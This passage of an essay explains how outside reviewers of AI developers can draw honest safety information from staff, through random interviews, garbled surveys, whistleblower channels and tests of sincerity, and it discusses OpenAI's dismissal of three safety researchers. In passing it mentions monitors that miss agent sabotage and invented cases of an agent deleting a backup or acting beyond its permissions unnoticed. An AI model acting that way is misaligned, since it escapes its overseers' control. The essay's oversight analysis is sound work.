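Balesni had given Greenblatt a proposal that companies should avoid AI designs whose reasoning humans can't read. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers say Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

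OpenAI denies this. It says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that they had violated policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Its public statement referred to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' letter described. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

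OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which written rule they broke. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the news site. It also isn't known whether other employees used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs. The answer would be some of the best evidence about OpenAI's motive.

The public evidence is ambiguous. All three had pressed for outside scrutiny or a slower pace of development, which fits their account, but people who work closely with outsiders also have the most opportunities to share something they shouldn't. The blogger thezvi quotes an earlier post in which Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI therefore tolerated some blunt public criticism, which is evidence that it doesn't punish all dissent, though it might still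 have punished closeness to outside reviewers.

Later events have not settled the matter. In their October letter, the House Democrats asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They requested answers by November 13 and a promise not to fire staff who share safety information. METR has since hired Greenblatt. When OpenAI announced its embedded assessors on November 16, the three objected that the terms would make it easy for the company to hide things, according to thezvi.

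### What the dismissals mean for a reviewer

OpenAI's dismissal of the researchers can make interviews with its staff less informative whatever the true reason was, because employees can only decide whether to talk to a reviewer based on what they believe happened. If OpenAI punished the researchers for their views, its staff have an obvious reason to be afraid. Even if it dismissed them over a serious leak that it won't describe, an innocent employee can't tell how that leak differed from what they are about to tell the reviewer.

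Korbak said the researchers had heard from former colleagues who were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute and was repeating what others said, so this is weak evidence of how widespread the fear is. NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* quotes the letter's complaint that such abrupt dismissals "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized". OpenAI could answer that it has the right to enforce its confidentiality rules, and that privacy prevents it from explaining individual cases. Both points are fair, but neither would reassure employees who are afraid to speak.

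Clear rules would help, and the researchers' letter asked for them. Before the interviews start, the reviewer should get the developer to send all staff a written notice that:

- says that talking to the reviewer is part of their job
- lists the subjects they may not discuss, and permits everything else
- names the approved ways to contact the reviewer, including any messaging apps
- promises that nobody will suffer for what they say within these rules

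A list of forbidden subjects is better than a list of permitted ones because it lets staff assume that anything unlisted is allowed. Anthropic took roughly this approach with METR, telling employees to share information except in certain categories, according to the Hindustan Times report. The notice should come from somebody senior enough to dismiss people, since a promise from the communications team would give staff little assurance.

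OpenAI's pilot gives its assessors less freedom. Sydney Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and Mother Jones reports that OpenAI must pre-approve the researchers Transluce can contact. If Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm an employee's statement for publication, OpenAI learns that somebody has talked, and a short list of approved staff makes it easier to guess who. Apollo would protect its sources better by looking for independent evidence first and asking OpenAI only if it finds none.

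### How to run the interviews

The reviewer should choose interviewees at random from a full staff list that includes contractors and people who left in the past year. In 2025 METR could interview only one Anthropic employee, after the company had asked for volunteers. People who volunteer may be unusually content or unusually angry, and managers are likely to pick people they consider reliable. Random selection also gives employees some protection, because they didn't ask to speak.

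Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 of a developer's 400 staff know about a serious problem. If the reviewer interviews 20 staff at random, there is about an 88% chance that at least one of them knows. If 30 of the 40 work in a 60-person monitoring team, interviewing just five people from that team at random gives a 97% chance. It therefore makes sense to draw most names from the teams closest to the system, and some from elsewhere in case the reviewer has misjudged which teams those are.

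Each interview should be private, with no manager or company lawyer in the room. The reviewer should ask everyone the same main questions and keep the meetings to the same length, because colleagues will suspect that someone who returns after two hours instead of 40 minutes raised a concern. The reviewer should also explain what they can't keep secret. If only three people work on a safeguard, readers will know that an unnamed criticism of it came from one of them, so the reviewer may need to find the same fact in a document before using it.

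Some questions make it easier to admit a doubt. An engineer who is asked "What would you fix if the release slipped by a month?" can describe a weakness without accusing anybody. "What do your colleagues worry about?" lets people present their own concern as someone else's, so the reviewer should not treat the answer as proof that several people share it.

The reviewer should ask staff for written estimates before any discussion. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, did this in a meeting with three NASA engineers and their manager. In *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988), he describes giving each of them a piece of paper and asking for the probability that an engine failure would prevent a flight from being completed. The engineers' answers came to about 1 in 200, 1 in 200 and 1 in 300. The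 manager wrote that he couldn't quantify it, but when Feynman pressed him, he gave a figure of 1 in 100,000.

Feynman found a similar split in estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle. In his appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that they ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher risks and managers gave the very low ones. He noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, about 1 in 68.

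If Feynman had asked for the estimates aloud, the engineers might have moved towards their manager's figure, or the manager might have answered for all of them. Having them write their estimates first preserved the disagreement. But the engineers answered after Challenger had exploded, which could have made them more pessimistic, so a reviewer should collect estimates before anything has gone wrong.

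Everyone has to estimate the probability of the same event. If the reviewer asks for "the chance of a serious incident", an engineer may think of a deleted database while an executive thinks of a national emergency. A better question is, "What is the probability that, in the next six months, an internal agent will do something it lacks permission to do and nobody will notice for at least a day?"

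The reviewer can then compare answers by seniority. Suppose the median answer, in figures that are also invented, is 15% among engineers, 5% among their team leaders and 0.5% among executives. Concerns may not be reaching senior staff, but the executives might also know about a safeguard that the engineers don't. The reviewer should ask people at each level to explain their own number and then check their reasons, without revealing who gave the other figures. Close agreement between levels is less reassuring if everyone has recently read the same risk report.

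### Surveys that hide individual answers

Even in a private interview, an employee has to trust the reviewer. A survey can instead protect employees by ensuring that no one can tell from a recorded answer what a particular person said.

Stanley Warner proposed one method in *Randomized Response* (1965). Each person spins a pointer that nobody else can see. In this example, it has a 70% chance of landing on "I am withholding a safety concern" and a 30% chance of landing on "I am not withholding a safety concern". The person says only whether the statement is true for them. If π is the share of staff who are withholding a concern, then:

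share answering "yes" = 0.7π + 0.3(1 − π)

If 38% say yes, π is (0.38 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 20%. The reviewer learns the share but can't tell which of the people who said yes have a concern.

People can still protect themselves by lying. In this example, there is a 37% chance that someone who says yes is withholding a concern, compared with about 10% for someone who says no. Saying no therefore looks safer whatever the pointer shows, and even an employee with nothing to hide may refuse to say yes. *When and Why Randomized Response Techniques (Fail to) Elicit the Truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) found that the method could produce lower estimates than a direct question, and even impossible negative ones.

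Chassang and Zehnder (2019) studied an alternative in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*. In a garbled survey, people answer a direct question and a computer changes some of the answers. It leaves every "yes" alone but records a random share, *g*, of the "no" answers as "yes". Anyone whose manager sees a recorded "yes" can truthfully say that the computer may have put it there. The employee doesn't have to follow odd instructions or say anything false. The recorded share of "yes" answers, *r*, is the true share plus the changed answers:

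*r* = π + *g*(1 − π)

π = (*r* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

Suppose the computer changes 20% of the "no" answers, and 36% of all the recorded answers are "yes". The estimate is:

(0.36 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 20%

With 100 respondents, the standard error is √(0.36 × 0.64 / 100) / 0.80, or about 6 percentage points, so the true share is plausibly between about 8% and 32%. Warner's method, with the pointer above, would have a standard error of about 12 points. The standard error for a direct question would be only 4 points if everyone answered honestly, but the survey is for situations in which some people won't.

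More garbling gives people more protection and the reviewer less precision. The table assumes 100 respondents, of whom 20% are withholding a concern.

| Share of "no" answers changed | Expected share recorded as "yes" | Chance that a recorded "yes" is real | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 100% | 4.0 points |
| 10% | 28% | 71% | 5.0 points |
| 20% | 36% | 56% | 6.0 points |
| 40% | 52% | 38% | 8.3 points |

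In Chassang and Zehnder's laboratory experiments, garbling revealed more than direct questions did. Randomised response also worked much better than their theory predicted, so a reviewer shouldn't dismiss it entirely. Some participants made false accusations, which slightly distorted the results.

The strongest evidence comes from a field trial reported in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023). Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed workers by phone at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. They asked the workers about their managers' behaviour, and garbled the answers of some but not others.

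| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase with garbling | Approximate rate with garbling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1.5% | 290% | 5.9% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 271% | 6.7% |
| Threats | 9.9% | 45% | 14.4% |

These rates already exclude the answers that the computer changed. A manufacturer that relied on direct questions would have missed roughly three-quarters of the reports of physical harassment. The researchers also tried building rapport with workers and leaving workers' team names off the answers, but neither significantly increased reporting. This suggests that a friendly manner and a promise of anonymity may not be enough for a reviewer to find out what staff are withholding.

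AI engineers are in a different position from garment workers, and a doubt about a monitor is less clear-cut than being hit by a manager. Nobody appears to have published a garbled survey of an AI developer's safety staff, so we can only guess the size of the effect there. The estimate in the main example would also be almost useless for a small team, because the standard error rises from 6 points with 100 respondents to about 17 with 12.

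The reviewer should run the survey on its own software, explain the garbling beforehand and store only the garbled answers. It should ask a definite question, such as "In the past year, have you kept a serious safety concern about this system from your managers or from us?" The survey can't reveal what the concern is. But if it suggests that 20% of staff are withholding one, and 20 interviews have produced nothing, the reviewer knows that the interviews aren't working and can try other ways to reach people.

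### What silence proves

Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a system has a serious problem, interviews five employees, and hears nothing alarming. How reassuring this is depends on *q*, the probability that an interviewee would mention the problem if it existed. The calculation makes two assumptions:

- The interviewees decide independently, so one person's silence doesn't make another's more likely.
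- There are no false alarms, so nobody reports a serious problem when none exists.

If there is a problem, the chance that all five stay silent is (1 − *q*)^5. If there isn't one, they are certain to stay silent. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a problem after five silent interviews is:

0.2(1 − *q*)^5 / [0.2(1 − *q*)^5 + 0.8]

If each person would speak with probability 10%, (1 − *q*)^5 is about 0.59, and the probability of a problem falls only from 20% to about 13%. If each would speak with probability 60%, that figure is about 0.01, and the probability falls to about 0.3%.

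| Chance that each person would speak | After 5 silent interviews | After 20 silent interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 13% | 3% |
| 30% | 4% | 0.02% |
| 60% | 0.3% | Almost 0% |

If dismissals frighten staff and cut their chance of speaking up from 60% to 10%, five interviews in which no one raises a concern leave the probability of a serious problem about 50 times as high as they would have before the dismissals. A reviewer who still interprets silence the same way will be far too confident that there is no serious problem.

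An interviewee will reveal a problem only if they know about it and are willing to mention it. If one in six employees knows, and 60% of those would speak, then *q* for a randomly chosen employee is only 10%. This is another reason to concentrate interviews in the teams most likely to know.

Independence is the more doubtful of the two assumptions. If a company lawyer briefed all five interviewees that morning, they may all stay silent for the same reason. In the extreme case, either all of them would speak or none would, and five interviews would provide no more evidence than one. If the chance of speaking is 60%, silence from all five would then lower the probability of a problem to about 9%, instead of 0.3%. Including former employees helps because they are less likely to have been briefed or threatened at work, though they may have signed agreements that restrict what they can say.

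When staff seldom report real problems, false alarms make their silence even weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a serious problem exists, and that each person interviewed would have a 10% chance of reporting it. Without false alarms, five interviews in which nobody reports a problem would lower the probability of one to about 13%. If each person also has a 5% chance of reporting a serious problem when there is none, the same five interviews lower it only to about 16%.

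The reviewer can get a rough idea of *q* by using a problem it already knows about. Suppose the incident log shows that an agent deleted a backup in March, and the reviewer interviews ten people who worked on the repair. The reviewer asks each of them an open question about recent failures, without mentioning the backup. If only two bring it up, people at this developer probably don't volunteer much. They might be even less willing to discuss something that the reviewer could not have found in a log, so 20% is more likely to be too high than too low. (This example is invented.)

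### Whistleblower channels and their limits

Some people who will never raise a concern in an interview might raise it through a channel they can use when they are ready. In the June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns about risk with a company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. All the signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

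California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, meets part of this request. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against covered employees for certain disclosures or to use contracts to prevent those disclosures. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with officers and directors at least every three months. If an employee who sues shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

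The protection has several gaps that matter to a reviewer:

- It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors and many ordinary engineers are outside it.
- The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's rules on frontier AI. A suspicion that a monitor performs worse than advertised might not qualify, although those rules do ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.
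- It protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. An independent reviewer is not on the list.

An employee who tells METR or Apollo about a problem therefore can't rely on SB 53 to protect that disclosure. The law apparently would not have protected the OpenAI researchers' talks with METR and Redwood either, whatever the researchers said, though it might have covered warnings they gave to their own managers. Other employment laws may help in some cases, but a lawsuit can take years, and even a researcher who wins will have spent them without the job.

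Since November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office has run an online tool for anonymously reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. Anonymity protects people only if the content of their report doesn't identify them, and a detailed technical complaint may point to just two or three employees.

Aviation offers a model for a confidential reporting channel. Since 1976, pilots and other staff have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes identifying details before anyone at the FAA sees the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. This works partly because NASA doesn't enforce the rules and has no reason to punish anyone. An AI reviewer, or a separate body that serves several reviewers, could collect reports from developers' staff on similar terms.

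Until the law protects disclosures to reviewers, the review agreement must. It should forbid the developer from retaliating against staff for what they tell the reviewer, and from searching phones or messages to find out who spoke. The developer will want an exception for suspected theft of secrets, which is reasonable if an outside arbitrator decides when it applies. Employees should be able to enforce these protections themselves, because a reviewer that hopes to be invited back may be reluctant to enforce them. Staff should also be able to contact the reviewer for some months after the report appears, since an employee who kept quiet in an interview may decide to speak after reading that the reviewer found nothing wrong.

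## Judging whether a stated concern is sincere

When someone raises a concern, the reviewer has to decide how much weight to give it. An engineer who says the monitor is unsafe might believe it, or she might want the monitoring team's budget. An executive who says it is safe may also have ulterior motives. The reviewer should ask separately whether the speaker believes the claim, whether it is true, and whether it matters.

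### Belief, truth and importance

A self-interested warning can be correct, so self-interest alone is not a good reason to dismiss one. In November 2000 the investor Jim Chanos began betting that Enron's share price would fall, and he told a journalist that the company's accounts looked wrong. He stood to make money if people believed him. Enron had committed one of the largest accounting frauds in American history, and it went bankrupt in December 2001.

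A sincere warning can be mistaken. In 2008 two men sued in a federal court in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. There is little reason to doubt their sincerity, but the collider began smashing particles together in 2009 and the disaster they feared has not happened. Sincere reassurances can also be mistaken. Anthropic probably believed its first answer to METR about training pressure on the chain of thought, but later had to correct it.

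A concern can also be sincere, true and unimportant. Suppose an engineer correctly reports that a monitor misses 30% of sabotage in a test environment that no agent has used for a year. The reviewer can note this and move on.

It usually makes sense to consider a concern's importance before its sincerity. If a claim would change the review's conclusion and a log can settle it, the reviewer should check the log, whatever they think of the speaker. Sincerity matters most when the reviewer has to rely on someone's judgement, as when a researcher says she has worked with a model for months and doesn't trust it.

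### Why demeanour is a poor guide

People are only slightly better than chance at telling when someone is lying, though most think they can. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined research from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special aids or training. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Police officers and other professionals do no better than the public.

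An impression of honesty is very weak evidence that a speaker is telling the truth. People judged 61% of true statements and 53% of lies to be true, so a truthful speaker is only about 1.15 times as likely as a liar to seem honest.

People may be bad at spotting lies because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few signs to see. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested both explanations in four meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. People strongly associated lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59), but they failed mainly because liars and truth-tellers behave so similarly. Teaching a reviewer to watch for better signs would therefore achieve little. It could also do harm, because a nervous engineer who explains things badly may seem incompetent, while an executive with media training will not.

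### Better ways to question people

Interviewers are better at judging whether someone is lying when they hold back evidence until the person has given a full account. Researchers in Sweden had 82 police trainees each interview one mock suspect, who was either lying or telling the truth. Half of the trainees had learned to use the evidence strategically. They judged 35 of 41 suspects correctly (85.4%), compared with 23 of 41 (56.1%) for the other half. Because the groups were small, the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 48 percentage points.

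According to *Police officers' use of evidence to elicit admissions*, guilty suspects who don't know what evidence the investigator has typically contradict it, while innocent suspects are usually forthcoming. A liar who sees the evidence first can make up a story that fits it.

Suppose an engineer says her team tested the monitor on subtle sabotage, but the reviewer has a job log that lists only crude cases. Before mentioning the log, the reviewer should ask who wrote the subtle cases, when they ran and where the results are. She may name a test that the log doesn't cover. If she can't, the reviewer should show her the log and ask her to explain it. A contradiction is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove she lied, since she might have confused two monitors. Asking before showing the log works less well if she knows which records the developer handed over, because a careful liar will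 avoid contradicting them.

Unexpected questions and separate interviews work best together. In 2009 the psychologist Aldert Vrij and his colleagues separately interviewed pairs of people who said they had eaten lunch together in a restaurant, though some pairs had invented the lunch. The pairs who lied had prepared for the obvious questions, but their answers matched less well when the interviewer asked about the layout of the room or told them to draw it. The researchers could correctly classify up to 80% of people this way. Unexpected questions don't always work this well. In a police study on detecting false intentions, investigators trained to ask how people planned to carry out their intentions were right 65% of the time, compared with 55% for untrained colleagues, a difference that was not statistically significant.

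An AI reviewer could ask two engineers separately how they chose the hard test cases and which ones they rejected. The answers should include details the reviewer can check, such as a run number or the name of a colleague who objected.

These methods will probably work less well in a real review, for several reasons. People who lie in laboratory studies know that they are lying, usually about something they did an hour ago, and have little to lose if they fail. Motivated reasoning may have led a developer's staff to believe a hopeful claim, in which case there is no lie to detect. Liars may also be rarer in a real review. If 50 of 1,000 interviewees are lying and a method is right 85% of the time about liars and truth-tellers alike, it will flag about 43 liars and about 143 honest people.

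A reviewer cannot use logs to disprove a forecast. If a researcher says the next model will probably learn to deceive its monitor, the reviewer can only check whether the researcher has acted as though she believed it, for instance by telling colleagues the same thing before the review began.

### What a costly warning can show

Economists call an action a costly signal if others can learn something from it because not everyone would accept the sacrifice it requires. A warning that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence that the speaker believes it, since anybody can give one. The evidence is stronger if the speaker loses a job over the warning, provided that people who believe the warning are more willing to accept that loss than people who don't.

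Suppose the reviewer thinks it equally likely that a researcher believes her warning and that she doesn't. She then resigns in order to repeat it in public. Among people in her position, 30% of those who believed such a warning would do this, but only 5% of those who didn't. (These numbers are invented.) The resignation is six times likelier from a sincere speaker:

odds of sincerity = 1 × (0.30 / 0.05) = 6 to 1

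probability of sincerity = 6 / 7 ≈ 86%

The table compares this with weaker evidence and other starting points.

| Chance of sincerity beforehand | After she seems honest in an interview (ratio 1.15) | After a mildly costly warning (ratio 2) | After a very costly warning (ratio 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 33% | 60% |
| 50% | 54% | 67% | 86% |
| 80% | 82% | 89% | 96% |

The resignation raises the chance that she is right by much less than it raises the chance that she is sincere. Suppose 30% of sincere warnings of this kind turn out to be true, and 10% of insincere ones. Her resignation would then raise the chance that her warning is true from 20% to about 27%.

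Reassurances should also be checked for sincerity. An executive who owns shares in the developer has a financial reason to say that a system is safe whether or not he believes it, so his statement is weak evidence of what he thinks. It would be stronger evidence if he stood to lose something by being wrong. For example, he could let outsiders design a test and agree in advance to delay the release if the system fails, which he would have reason to refuse if he privately expected it to fail.

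### Resignations and forfeited equity

Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI is one of the clearest costly signals the AI industry has produced. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, puts the equity he risked at $2 million. OpenAI dropped the policy after a public outcry, but this doesn't weaken the signal, because it depends on what Kokotajlo expected when he refused.

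Other departures are harder to interpret. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had left the company by May 2024. OpenAI had reportedly fired two of them for allegedly leaking information, and only some of the others said publicly that they left over safety. The eight also shouldn't count as independent opinions, because several had worked on the same team and had presumably discussed their worries.

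Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, said it had been "struggling for compute", although the company had promised the team 20% of its computing power. His complaint was especially useful because a reviewer with the allocation records could check it without judging his motives.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) usefully points out that Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for a total of about three years, can testify to what many people there think but not to whether they are right. Marcus, an AI researcher and persistent critic of the industry, is sure they are wrong.

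Several other motives can look like sincerity:

- The speaker may gain more than they lose. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that critics of AI companies can get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups.
- They may be about to lose the job anyway, or be angry with a manager.
- They may already have sold enough shares to be rich, so the remaining equity matters less to them.
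- Their friends may admire people who resign on principle.

If motives like these would lead 15% of insincere speakers to resign, rather than 5%, the ratio in the invented example falls from six to two, and the probability of sincerity falls from 86% to 67%. But the reviewer needs some evidence that the speaker had such a motive. Marcus complains that people attacked Coxon with false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus is dismissive of Coxon's forecast, which makes his defence of Coxon more credible.

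Someone who expects a catastrophe by 2030 has less use for shares they can sell in 2032, so a believer gives up less than a sceptic by forfeiting equity. This difference makes the forfeiture better evidence of belief, even though the believer's sacrifice is smaller. It adds nothing to the evidence that a catastrophe will happen.

Staying in the job doesn't prove that someone is insincere. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, but he did not resign. He may think he can reduce the risk from inside, and he is also paid to be there. A sincere person and an insincere one could both easily have stayed, so his staying is weak evidence either way.

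### The Bayesian truth serum

A reviewer who wants honest opinions from a whole department can't wait for people to resign. In 2004, Drazen Prelec, a behavioural economist at MIT, proposed a method he called the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards honest answers even when nobody can check them. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns points if it is more common than people predicted.

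The score has two parts:

information score = ln(actual share giving your answer / average predicted share for that answer)

prediction score = the sum, over all the answers, of: actual share × ln(your predicted share / actual share)

total score = information score + α × prediction score

The average is a geometric mean, and α is a positive number that sets how much the prediction counts. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

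The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An engineer who doubts the monitor will usually give a higher estimate of how many colleagues doubt it than an engineer who has no doubts. She therefore expects the group as a whole to underestimate how common her doubt is, and so expects "yes" to score well.

Suppose 100 staff answer the question "Do you have a serious doubt about the monitor?", and 30 of them do. Those with a doubt predict that 30% will say yes, those without one predict 15%, and everybody knows that people reason this way. (These numbers are invented.) If everyone is honest, the average predictions are about 18.5% for yes and 80.2% for no, so the information scores are:

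yes: ln(0.30 / 0.185) ≈ +0.49

no: ln(0.70 / 0.802) ≈ −0.14

With α set at 1, those who said no also lose about 0.07 for their inaccurate predictions. They would still have answered honestly, because they expected only 15% to say yes. The table gives the information score each kind of person expects from each answer.

| | Expects from "yes" | Expects from "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Has a serious doubt | +0.49 | −0.14 |
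| Has no serious doubt | −0.10 | +0.03 |

The Bayesian truth serum scores survey answers to reward honesty, but honesty is a respondent's best strategy only if they expect the others to be honest. The method also assumes a large group, and that people with the same opinion make the same predictions about others' answers because they started from the same beliefs about the group. Respondents must care more about their score than about their reasons to lie, which is a demanding assumption for someone who fears being fired. The method also rewards people for saying what they think, whether or not it is true, so if everyone in a department sincerely believes something false, they will report that false belief.

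John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices*, used Prelec's formula for judging truthfulness in an anonymous survey of academic psychologists. They invited 5,964 psychologists to answer questions about ten dubious research practices, and 2,155 responded. The researchers promised a donation to charity for every respondent, and told one group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful the formula judged their answers to be.

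| Practice | Admitted in the ordinary survey | Admitted with the truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping data collection early because the desired result had appeared | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Reporting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Only the differences for early stopping and for unexpected findings passed the study's strict test of statistical significance. Admissions tended to rise most for the practices that psychologists found hardest to defend, as one would expect if the serum was overcoming embarrassment. But respondents never saw the details of the formula, so the promise that lying would cost a charity money might have worked just as well with a different formula or none at all.

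Later results are mixed. The serum improved honesty in some large online experiments where researchers knew how honest answers should be distributed. In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people sensitive questions. Those in the serum group agreed less often with socially undesirable statements, although the method was supposed to make them agree more often. They describe their study as the second preregistered one to cast doubt on the method.

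A reviewer shouldn't rely on the scoring, and a survey that hides individual answers is a better choice when staff are afraid. The prediction question is still useful, even if no one is paid a bonus. If 30% of engineers have a serious doubt and their managers predict 3%, the reviewer learns that concerns aren't reaching the managers.

### Real dissenters and appointed critics

Some developers appoint people to criticise their safety arguments, as OpenAI proposes to do with its dissent reports. An appointed critic may not believe the criticism, and psychologists have tested whether this matters to the people who hear it.

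*how to make the best decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant preferred a low award and learned that two others did too. In some groups, a third person argued for a high award, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The researchers had scripted the arguments, so they were identical in both cases. Participants who heard a devil's advocate mainly thought of further reasons for their original view, while those who heard a genuine dissenter gave more consideration to other possibilities.

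The researchers then tried three versions of the devil's advocate. Participants knew that he agreed with his assigned position, knew that he disagreed with it, or didn't know what he thought. People produced more and better solutions with the genuine dissenter than with any of the three advocates, surprisingly even the one who believed his own argument. Perhaps people take an objection less seriously when it is somebody's job to raise it.

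In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three and found that including someone who really preferred another option reduced a group's confirmation bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates and could identify the best one only by pooling what each member knew. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever succeeded. Disagreement helped even when every member's first choice was wrong, so a sincere critic can improve a decision without being right.

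Appointed critics are still better than none. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite Schwenk's 1990 summary of research, which found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. The experiments above measured how small groups reacted to an argument they heard once, whereas a developer's internal critic may have months and access to the code. A bug the critic finds is real whether or not the critic was worried beforehand.

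A developer should try to appoint internal critics who already disagree with its safety argument. The reviewer can ask each critic what they thought of the argument before they were appointed, and whether they would have written the same criticism unasked. Appointing critics formally has the advantage of giving nervous employees permission to object. A developer could keep that advantage by letting people volunteer and promising to protect anyone who writes a dissent.

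### The charge that warnings are marketing

Critics often say that AI leaders warn about extinction to sell AI. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes a good case for this. OpenAI and Anthropic are considering share offerings that could value them at more than a trillion dollars, and investors will pay that much only for an extraordinarily powerful technology. Warnings that AI could end civilisation make it sound powerful enough to do office work too. Serazio accepts that the risk may be real, and says that the warnings help sales whether or not anyone intends them to.

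Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) also accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. It calls their warnings "criti-hype", a term coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* suggests that companies struggling to finance and build enough data centres might welcome an agreed slowdown, because they would have had to slow down anyway.

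Alexander replies that AI leaders gave the same warnings long before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei took part in a recorded discussion about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Many people with no product to promote are worried too. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He also thinks such warnings would be very foolish marketing. Big Technology agrees, because the warnings have led politicians to call for hearings and pauses that could damage OpenAI's and Anthropic's share offerings.

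The 2013 discussion is strong evidence that Amodei didn't invent his fears to raise money. It doesn't rule out that commercial interests now affect when he voices them or which policies he recommends. The survey shows the belief is common outside the companies, but academics may have picked up some of it from the industry. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that AI companies have been allowed to set the terms of the debate, and that journalists rarely ask where insiders' claims come from.

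Alexander is too quick to call all the cynical stories clearly false. He has good evidence against a deliberate plot, but Serazio's claim is about the effect of the warnings, and a sincere warning can still be good advertising. Serazio also gives a reviewer no reason to think the warnings are wrong, since a company can profit from fear of a real danger, as smoke alarm companies do.

A reviewer with access to non-public information could test the charge of insincerity better than any of these writers by comparing people's public warnings with what they said and did in private.

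| Evidence | Would suggest sincerity | Would suggest marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Old internal messages | The same fears, before they were useful | No sign of the fears until a funding round |
| Internal risk estimates | Close to the public ones | Much lower than the public ones |
| Publicity plans | Staff worry that the warning will hurt sales | Staff time the warning to help a launch |
| Costly decisions | Delays or spending that the company would otherwise have avoided | No change in plans |

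Alexander quotes one such record, a New Yorker report that in 2017 Amodei, then at OpenAI, hired an adviser who told executives how the company might avert a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps by forming a coalition of AI labs. According to the adviser, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. The adviser's proposal resembles what Amodei called for publicly in September 2026, and in 2017 no customers were present to impress. However, the account relies partly on the adviser's memory years later.

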